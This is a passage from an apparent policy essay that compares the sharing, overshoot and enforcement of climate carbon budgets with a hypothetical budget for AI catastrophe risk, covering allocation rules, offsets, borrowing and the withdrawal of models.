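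Some researchers also discount old emissions. *Climate Fairness and Growth* (Hale, Halling and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 2 percent a year, so a tonne from 1850 counts about a thirtieth as much as one from 2022. One reason is that later emitters have more efficient technology, which seems fair to count. The other is that some of the old carbon dioxide has left the air, but this fits poorly with a carbon budget, in which a tonne counts the same whenever people emit it.

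Apart from grandfathering, the rules give similar results on some points. Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions to the Paris Agreement*, excluded grandfathering as inequitable and divided the warming from all greenhouse gases in several other ways. Under each of these, between 84 and 90 countries had used up their shares for 1.5 °C by 2021. Under the central version, South Korea still had 52 percent of its share left in 1990 but had used it all by 2006. China used up its share in 2021, when India still had 77 percent of its share left.

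Many countries that have used up their shares couldn't get back within them through cuts at home, so they would have to pay for cuts abroad. In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025) estimate those payments at 0.5 to 7.4 trillion dollars in 2030 alone. There may also be too little unused allowance to buy. Hale and colleagues assumed an older, larger budget of 500 GtCO2 and that poorer countries reach rich-country incomes by 2050 with their own technology. In that scenario, some countries would have 180 GtCO2 to spare, while others would fall short by a combined 1,073 GtCO2.

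### Why countries set their own pledges

In 1992 governments agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Everyone could sign the agreement because it didn't specify how much the responsibilities differed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only, mostly as percentages of their 1990 emissions. The United States never ratified it, and American senators objected in particular that it exempted China and India.

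Hundreds of billions of tonnes are at stake, and each government can find a defensible rule that suits it. Li and colleagues think it "arguably impossible" for governments to agree on one. The Paris Agreement avoided the dispute by letting each country choose its pledge and explain why it is fair, which is a large part of why nearly every country joined. The disagreement extends to money. Bansard, who leads the team behind the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, reports strong opposition among all types of donor country to an international rule for sharing the cost of climate finance.

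### Shares in court

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to enforcing a national carbon budget in March 2021. The government's environmental advisers had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 GtCO2 from 2020 onwards. They aimed for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.75 °C and used Germany's 1.1 percent share of the world's population. Grandfathering, which divides the budget by share of emissions, would have roughly doubled the figure, because Germany produced about 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. The climate law allowed a little over 6 GtCO2 by 2030, which left less than 1 GtCO2 for all later years.

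The judges didn't treat 6.7 GtCO2 as an exact limit, because both the global budget and Germany's share of it were too uncertain. They found no sharing rule in the constitution, but they held that Germany could not choose its share arbitrarily, or escape its duty by arguing that nobody could determine the share.

The complainants won on a different point. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), one generation may not use up much of the budget if that leaves the next with drastic cuts and severe losses of freedom. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan for the years after 2030, and parliament reformed the law in June 2021. In *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, Buser (2021) considers the court's order rather limited because of uncertainty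 about the national budget. The campaign group Germanwatch concluded that the judges had suggested a budget approach without making it binding.

The International Court of Justice addressed this question for all states in a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025. It held that equity and differentiated responsibility guide the interpretation of climate treaties but create no new obligations. It also declined to apply the polluter-pays principle, which appears in none of those treaties. The United States and Kuwait had argued that nobody could review what countries put in their pledges, according to the legal site Just Security. The judges disagreed, finding that countries don't have complete discretion and that the standard for a pledge depends partly on a country's cumulative emissions and circumstances, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025*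 (2025). They gave no formula for converting that standard into tonnes of emissions.

### The same rules for AI

The Delegation Risk Framework suggests AI versions of four of these rules but omits historical responsibility. To see whom each rule would favour, suppose three companies share an AI risk budget of 5 percent. The leader has 60 percent of their combined compute, the runner-up 30 percent and a newcomer 10 percent. Past projects by the leader and the runner-up carried risks of 2 percent and 1 percent. The shares below are in percentage points.

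| Rule | Leader | Runner-up | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute (grandfathering) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal shares | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Halfway between those two | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| In inverse proportion to compute (ability to pay) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Equal shares, counting past risk | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Grandfathering favours the leading company and, among states, the United States and China. It would also encourage companies to buy as many chips as they can before their shares are fixed. Climate researchers have a similar problem when they recalculate national shares from the latest emissions, because countries that delayed their cuts start from a higher level. Utrecht University's *Countries' carbon budget math is broken* describes a proposal to calculate each country's shortfall immediately and have the country close it through its own cuts or payments abroad.

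The Delegation Risk Framework's version of equal shares gives each AI system the same budget. But a company could then get a larger budget by building more systems, and a spam filter would get as much as a leading model. A closer parallel to equal carbon shares would divide the 5 points among countries by population. India would get about 0.9 and the United States about 0.2, which all American developers would have to share. They could continue at their present pace only by buying budget from populous countries with smaller AI industries.

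Allocating by ability to pay works worse for AI than for carbon. The website suggests smaller budgets for companies with advanced safety teams, which can afford to check their systems, and larger ones for early-stage projects, which need flexibility. A percentage point of risk is equally bad whoever creates it, but a less careful company will usually get less done for the same risk. The rule would therefore give most of the budget to those who use it least well.

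Contraction and convergence would start with current shares and move towards a fairer division as safety methods mature. Van den Berg's team used 2050 as its standard convergence date. On a similar schedule, today's leading AI companies would still have the largest shares when they built the most dangerous models.

Dividing the budget by historical responsibility would favour newcomers and states that have built little AI. The leader would object that its past risks harmed nobody and may have left no trace, except where a dangerous model is still in circulation. Any reduction in its share would also depend on a disputed estimate of those risks. But AI companies have a weaker excuse than the factory owners of 1850, who didn't know that their smoke would warm the planet. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, has published essays about the danger of AI.

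All these rules require somebody to decide who a given risk belongs to. An American company might train a model that runs in a data centre in the Gulf for a customer in Germany. The Delegation Risk Framework leaves open whether the developer, the business that deploys the system or the user should be responsible. Carbon accountants can at least assign a tonne of emissions to either the country that produces the goods or the country that consumes them and get the same world total.

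### What a share is good for

Poorer countries can reasonably demand a larger carbon share because people need energy to cook, keep warm and run hospitals, and in most countries much of it still comes from fossil fuels. Nobody has a similar need for extinction risk, though people may badly need what AI could provide, such as a new medicine. They can benefit from it without their own country or a local company being allowed to build a dangerous model. Fairness between countries would therefore depend more on who gets the benefits of AI than on who gets to take the risks.

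Carbon emissions also harm other people, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the harm from one country's emissions is limited by how much it emits. Ethiopia produces about 0.05 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, and if it ignored a climate treaty, the other countries could easily compensate. A share of AI risk limits how likely a catastrophe is but not how bad it would be, so a company with half a percentage point could cause the entire catastrophe without exceeding its share. A small state that hosted one reckless developer could matter more than all the careful ones combined.

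An AI risk budget can also be too small to divide among several companies. If building a leading model carries a risk of at least 1 percent and ten companies each get a share of 0.5 percent, none of them can build one. They would have to trade shares or merge until at least one had enough, which might leave a single project with enormous power. By contrast, even very small shares of a carbon budget are usable, because people can burn coal by the kilogram.

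Few companies have the necessary capability, so a deal among them might be easier to reach than one among nearly 200 countries. METR's risk assessment, for instance, covered four. But a market with four traders is unlikely to produce a fair price, and the richest could buy up allowances to keep rivals out. The people whose lives were at stake would have no part in the negotiation.

### Asking the people at risk

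In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the small field that studies existential risk for relying on the values of a powerful and unrepresentative minority, which they call "undemocratic" because the subject affects all of humanity. They want researchers to use surveys and deliberation to find out what the wider public thinks. Their criticism is of research and the policies that follow from it, but it applies even more strongly to permits that would let a few companies endanger everyone.

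The definition of catastrophe shouldn't be left to specialists. Under an influential early definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as a catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. On that definition, a permanent halt to AI might itself use up the risk budget, and developers could claim large shares on the grounds that they prevent stagnation. Many people would probably reject that reasoning if asked.

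Consent is hard to arrange, though. If everyone had to agree, one person could veto any project, while a majority vote would let some people gamble with other people's lives. Children and future generations couldn't vote at all, a problem the German judges also raised about climate policy. Giving everyone an equal permit that they could sell wouldn't solve this. With a 5 percent risk budget, someone who refused to sell would lower the total risk by about six in a trillion and would still be exposed to the risk from every permit that others sold.

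A citizens' assembly might be more practical. A random draw of 1,000 people worldwide would include about 180 Indians and 40 Americans. Members could hear from experts and developers, then recommend a total and the kinds of project that would justify using some of it. They would still be choosing for billions of others, and the experts would still disagree about the danger, but a random sample would represent the people at risk far better than the boards of four companies.

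### Paying for results with risk

On the opposite view, fairness among developers hardly matters, and a regulator should give the risk allowance to whoever can do the most good with it. If two companies could develop the same cancer treatment, one with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe and the other with 1 percent, there is no good reason to give them equal shares. Giving the whole allowance to the safer company also gives both a strong incentive to become safer.

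The climate equivalent is to cut emissions in whichever countries that costs least. Van den Berg's team found that only grandfathering gave the United States, the European Union and Japan a larger share. Governments can reduce the unfairness by dividing permits equally and then allowing trade, so that poor countries are paid for the permits they sell and emissions still happen where they are most valuable.

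A market in AI risk is less likely than a carbon market to allocate the risk to the uses that do the most good. The highest bidder would be the company that expected the most profit, or the government that expected the greatest military advantage. A regulator would have to make its own judgment of the public benefit, which developers would exaggerate.

Even with honest figures, ranking projects by benefit per unit of risk doesn't settle how much of the budget to use. Suppose the budget is 1 percent. One project offers 100 units of benefit for a risk of 1 percent, and another offers 60 units for 0.2 percent. The second offers three times as much benefit per unit of risk, but the regulator can't approve both without exceeding the budget. Somebody who wanted to use up the budget would choose the first project and get two-thirds more benefit for five times the risk. The people exposed to the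 risk might well prefer the second and leave the remaining 0.8 percentage points unused.

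## What happens when the budget is exceeded?

Governments never agreed on how to divide the carbon budget for 1.5 °C, and the world is about to exceed it. In October 2026, according to Carbon Brief, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) described passing 1.5 °C as "imminent and unavoidable". Forster and colleagues calculate that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade.

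The world is already over the stricter version of the budget, which is set for an 83 percent chance of success. That budget had 30 GtCO2 left, and projected emissions for 2026 are 43.3 GtCO2, which leaves a balance of about −13 GtCO2. A negative carbon budget is a physical quantity, the amount of CO2 that people would have to remove from the air, in addition to cancelling out any further emissions, to get back within the limit.

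In UNEP's lowest overshoot scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. The chance of keeping the peak that low is two in three, and the chance of the return is about even, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted by Desdemona Despair. Rogelj, who worked on UNEP's report, says the peak was 1.6 °C in earlier scenarios and rose because governments delayed cutting emissions.

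### Taking the carbon back out

Once net emissions reach zero, the temperature roughly levels off. To bring it down, people have to reach net-negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide than they emit. They can do this by planting forests, for example, or by building machines that capture the gas from the air and store it underground. If the TCRE also works in reverse, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C requires

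0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 GtCO2

which is more than five years of current emissions.

People now remove about 2.2 GtCO2 from the atmosphere a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), which covers an assessment by more than 50 scientists. At that rate, 0.1 °C of cooling would take a century even if all emissions stopped. Removal currently offsets only about 5 percent of emissions, so it slows warming but doesn't reverse it. Trees and other long-established methods account for 99.9 percent of removal. Newer methods, such as capture machines, remove about 2 million tonnes a year, equal to 25 minutes of global emissions.

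Lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would mean removing 220 GtCO2. Forestry costs $5 to $53 per tonne removed, so it could do this for $1 trillion to $12 trillion if there were enough land. For most methods, the upper estimates exceed $200 per tonne, which would bring the total to over $44 trillion. Delaying deep emissions cuts by ten years would mean removing at least another 150 GtCO2.

UNEP's lowest overshoot scenario requires removing about 320 GtCO2 this century. Based on the TCRE, that would cool the planet by only 0.14 °C, although the scenario peaks 0.2 to 0.3 °C above the limit. The gap is partly because the two temperatures have different likelihoods. The scenario has a two-in-three chance of staying below the stated peak, so its middle estimate for the peak is lower. Falling methane emissions can also provide some of the cooling.

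The return takes longer than the climb if removal is slower than emission was. Hornigold and Allen (2021), in *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies*, derive a rule of thumb for how long the temperature stays above the limit, assuming that emissions fall, and removal then grows, in straight lines:

years above the limit ≈ 2 × excess × (1 ÷ emissions at the start + 1 ÷ net removal at the end)

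An overshoot of 0.2 °C corresponds to an excess of 444 GtCO2. If the 1.5 °C budget runs out in early 2029 with emissions at 42 GtCO2 a year, emissions would have to fall steadily to zero over 21 years, by 2050, to limit the excess to this amount. If net removal then grows at the same pace, the temperature returns to 1.5 °C by 2071, when net removal reaches 42 GtCO2 a year. If net removal grows more slowly and reaches only 10 GtCO2 a year by the end, the return takes 89 years, until about 2139.

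In a September 2026 report on overshoot, UNEP concluded that even optimistic growth in carbon removal was unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century, according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). UNEP also warned that merely staying at net zero could fill the estimated storage capacity in sedimentary rock by 2200, as quoted in Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5C and must now remove carbon*.

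### What does not come back

Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide may cool the planet slightly less than emitting it warmed the planet, because the oceans respond slowly. Hornigold and Allen cite a modelling experiment in which carbon dioxide rose to four times its preindustrial level and then fell at the same rate. The cooling per tonne removed was 7 percent less than the warming per tonne emitted. At that rate, 0.1 °C of cooling would require removing about 240 GtCO2 instead of 220. The difference was smaller after smaller overshoots, and sometimes removing a tonne cooled the planet more than emitting it had warmed the planet.

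A larger problem is that peak warming is uncertain. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti et al., 2024) examines an emissions path on which warming most likely peaks near 1.5 °C, with no net-negative emissions required. The study ran this path through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model to cover the plausible ways the climate might respond. In a quarter of the runs, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required more than 400 GtCO2 of net removal. Governments that plan for a small overshoot could therefore get a much larger one.

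Even if the temperature returns to 1.5 °C, some effects of the overshoot will remain. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that every century above 1.5 °C adds about 40 cm to sea levels in 2300, on top of the roughly 80 cm expected without an overshoot. Surviving species may slowly return to places they had left, but the UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* warns that the disruption to ecosystems could be permanent. Cooling can't reverse extinctions or deaths from heatwaves during the overshoot, and a collapsed ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow.

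Some researchers have suggested reflecting sunlight to mask the temperature peak while carbon removal catches up. Hornigold and Allen calculate that holding a 2 °C peak down to 1.5 °C would mean reflecting sunlight for at least 80 years at recent rates of warming. If people stopped reflecting it abruptly, the temperature would rebound, so they call this warming "suppressed" rather than avoided.

All of this assumes that governments cut emissions fast enough to make a return possible. In November 2026 the Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate policies, warned that the world was heading for "irrecoverable overshoot", meaning warming would pass 1.5 °C and stay above it. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C by 2100 under current policies, and 1.9 °C even if governments do everything they have announced. Keeping the overshoot as small as possible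 would require emissions cuts of about 4 percent a year until 2030, rising to 9 percent a year after 2035.

The prospect of returning below the limit later can also weaken it. Schleussner and colleagues think it is misleading to present overshoot as another route to the same climate. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics criticizes UNEP for barely mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out. These sources aren't independent, since Schleussner and Ganti both worked at Climate Analytics, but the worry is reasonable because a government that expects its successors to remove the carbon has less reason to stop emitting it.

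### Two kinds of AI overshoot

Under an AI risk budget, "overshoot" could mean that developers took more risk than the budget allowed, or that the catastrophe happened. Either can occur without the other. The table compares two worlds with a budget of 5 percent, one where developers use exactly that much and one where they run a total risk of 8 percent.

| Total risk taken | Chance of no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe |
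|---|---|---|
| 5%, within the budget | 95% | 5% |
| 8%, over the budget | 92% | 8% |

Whether a catastrophe occurs would not prove whether everyone had obeyed the rules. The budget allows a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so one could happen even if everyone complied, and the world could also survive a violation. The problem is milder for carbon. The world could stay within a budget that gives a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C and still pass that limit, but scientists would measure the extra warming and governments could respond to it.

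If developers exceed the budget and no catastrophe follows, there is no damage to reverse, but there is also little pressure to enforce the limit. A regulator who wanted to punish a developer could identify no victims, while the developer could cite satisfied customers and perhaps a new medicine. The developer would also dispute the estimate and insist that the true risk had been 4 percent, not 8. Excess carbon has visible effects. The Climate Action Tracker's list of recent climate impacts includes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026. Governments have still been slow to act, and they would probably be slower if the only sign of an overshoot were a risk estimate.

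A penalty would have to depend on whether a developer had exceeded its risk budget, not on whether a catastrophe followed. For example, the developer's licence to train new models could lapse automatically when it exceeded the budget. The government would have to write that rule in advance, because the case for leniency would always look strong if no catastrophe had happened.

If the catastrophe happens, the budget can no longer be enforced. After extinction, nobody would be left to repair the damage, and after a permanent loss of control, the survivors would lack the power to repair it. People might not know for years whether a loss of control was permanent, and they would have good reason to try to end it. If they succeeded, the event would not count as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

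Lesser disasters are more like a carbon overshoot. Suppose an AI-driven attack cuts off a continent's electricity for two weeks and kills thousands of people. Nobody could undo the deaths, but engineers could restore the power, courts could order compensation, and governments could shut down the system responsible. Fines and insurance make sense for harms of this size because people would survive to pay and receive compensation. Limits that renew every year, like the tolerances Campos and colleagues suggested, also make sense for these harms.

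Lesser disasters also create pressure to act that a risk with no visible effects doesn't. Amodei cited an attack by a swarm of AI agents when he argued for slowing development. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis suggests that even a disaster that society recovers from can leave it weaker when the next one comes. A regulator should therefore record both how likely the event was to become a catastrophe and any lasting increase in the hazard.

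### Why later safety work refunds nothing

If emissions exceed the carbon budget, negative emissions can later bring the cumulative total back down. Cumulative hazard can stop rising but can't fall, because the chance of catastrophe in any month can't be less than zero.

Suppose developers create a hazard of 0.002 a month for two years. That uses 0.048 of the 0.0513 that a 5 percent budget allows and leaves 0.0033, which would last less than two months at the same rate. If safety researchers then cut the hazard to 0.0005 a month, the remainder lasts more than six months, but their work doesn't restore any of the 0.048 already used.

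If developers had already reached 0.08, no amount of safety work could bring the total back to 0.0513, because that would require a month in which the chance of survival was greater than 100 percent. Someone who accepts the replenishment argument might still stop counting the risk from earlier months, but not because safety had improved.

A refund does make sense for risk that a developer has been charged for but hasn't yet run. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and the regulator expects the model to add 0.0005 of risk a month for ten years. The regulator deducts the full 0.06 at release. After four years, better defences halve the monthly risk. The first four years have used 0.024, which the regulator doesn't return. The charge for the other six years falls from 0.036 to 0.018, so the regulator can return 0.018. This refund corrects a forecast, so the regulator should also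 raise the charge if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

### Borrowing, offsets and margins

Some rules that are tolerable for carbon would be reckless for AI, because nobody can undo a risk after taking it. If a British government borrows from its next carbon budget and doesn't make up for it with later cuts, a future government can still remove the extra carbon from the atmosphere.

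If a developer borrowed from its future risk allowance, the total risk would stay the same as long as it later ran correspondingly less. But if it borrowed from its 2030 allowance and caused a catastrophe in 2028, nobody would be able to make it offset the extra risk. If nothing went wrong, the developer could cite its clean record when asking to borrow again.

Borrowing also tends to use the allowance when it covers the fewest releases. At the pace of safety research in Gan's model, a release that adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard today would add about 0.007 next year. A developer who borrows 0.02 from next year's allowance to release today therefore gives up enough budget for nearly three such releases next year.

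The best argument for borrowing from future allowances is that in an emergency, a government might need a more capable model quickly to defend against a hostile one. If the rules forbade that, it would probably ignore them. Setting aside an emergency reserve at the start would meet the same need without relying on repayment. Letting developers carry unused allowance forward is less of a problem, because the total stays the same and the delay gives safety research more time.

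Carbon offsets can remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere or prevent future emissions, but AI offsets can only prevent future hazard. Suppose one developer wants to add 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and offers to pay for safeguards that cut a rival's future hazard from 0.03 to 0.01. If the safeguards work, and the rival would not have installed them anyway, the total stays at 0.03. But if only 16 percent of the promised reduction is real, as Probst and colleagues estimated for carbon credits, the total rises to about 0.047.

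A safeguard also has to be in place before the developer takes the risk, whereas a forest planted in 2040 can still absorb carbon dioxide emitted in 2030. A regulator who allowed offsets would therefore have to insist that the safeguards were installed and tested first. Developers might also claim credit for AI that prevents pandemics or nuclear war, which could count under Toby Ord's broader budget but not under one for AI alone.

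With carbon, part of the safety margin can come from removing emissions later. Schleussner and colleagues recommend building enough capacity to remove several hundred GtCO2 if the planet warms more than expected. They warn that relying heavily on removal to reach net zero leaves little room for correction. In CLICCS's *Overshooting 1.5 degrees* (2024), Ganti similarly argues that people shouldn't use up removal capacity to offset emissions they could avoid.

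The whole safety margin in an AI risk budget has to be set in advance. If assessors might be underestimating the hazard by a factor of three, developers who want to stay within 0.0513 should plan to use no more than 0.017, or 0.005 if the factor might be ten. Ganti's warning also applies to AI safeguards. If a developer adds a monitoring system and then uses the lower risk estimate to justify releasing a more dangerous model, it gains no margin. Wide margins would stop some safe projects, so developers would press regulators to narrow the margins after every year without a disaster.

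### When nothing is left

Once a carbon budget is exhausted, emissions must be net zero. Aircraft could still fly and cement works could still operate, as long as people removed as much carbon dioxide as these activities emitted. AI risk has no equivalent of carbon removal, so once an AI risk budget is exhausted, the hazard itself would have to be zero on a strict reading.

Banning new models would not achieve that, because models already in use would keep adding state hazard. Developers would have to withdraw models that people already relied on, perhaps including some in hospitals and power grids. The climate equivalent would be closing every coal-fired power station on the day the budget ran out, with no carbon removal to allow a slower phase-out.

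Nobody could withdraw a model with openly published weights, so the overdraft would keep growing whatever the regulator did.

Withdrawing everything else might even increase the danger. Suppose an open model's hazard is 0.15 percent a month on its own, but 0.05 percent while another company's model helps to detect attacks. If the defensive model itself adds a hazard of 0.05 percent a month, the total is 0.10 percent. A regulator who withdrew the defensive model would raise the total to 0.15 percent.

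Once the budget is exhausted, it is therefore sensible to demand the least further hazard, even if that isn't zero. UNEP has made a similar change for carbon, from trying to avoid overshoot to trying to limit its size and length. The danger is that every developer would describe its model as defensive. A regulator could make withdrawal the default and exempt a model only if its developer proved to outside testers that removing it would raise the total risk.

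Any exempted model would need continuous supervision for as long as anyone could run it. If monitoring cuts a model's hazard from 0.5 to 0.05 percent a month, the hazard returns to 0.5 percent as soon as the monitoring fails. Similarly, warming suppressed by reflecting sunlight would return if the reflection stopped.

A government could avoid a sudden shutdown by starting to withdraw models before the budget ran out. If the industry's hazard began at 0.005 a month and fell by a tenth every month, the total would approach but never exceed a 5 percent budget. But the hazard would have to fall by 72 percent in the first year, and developers would have to start retiring their most dangerous models while much of the budget was still unused.
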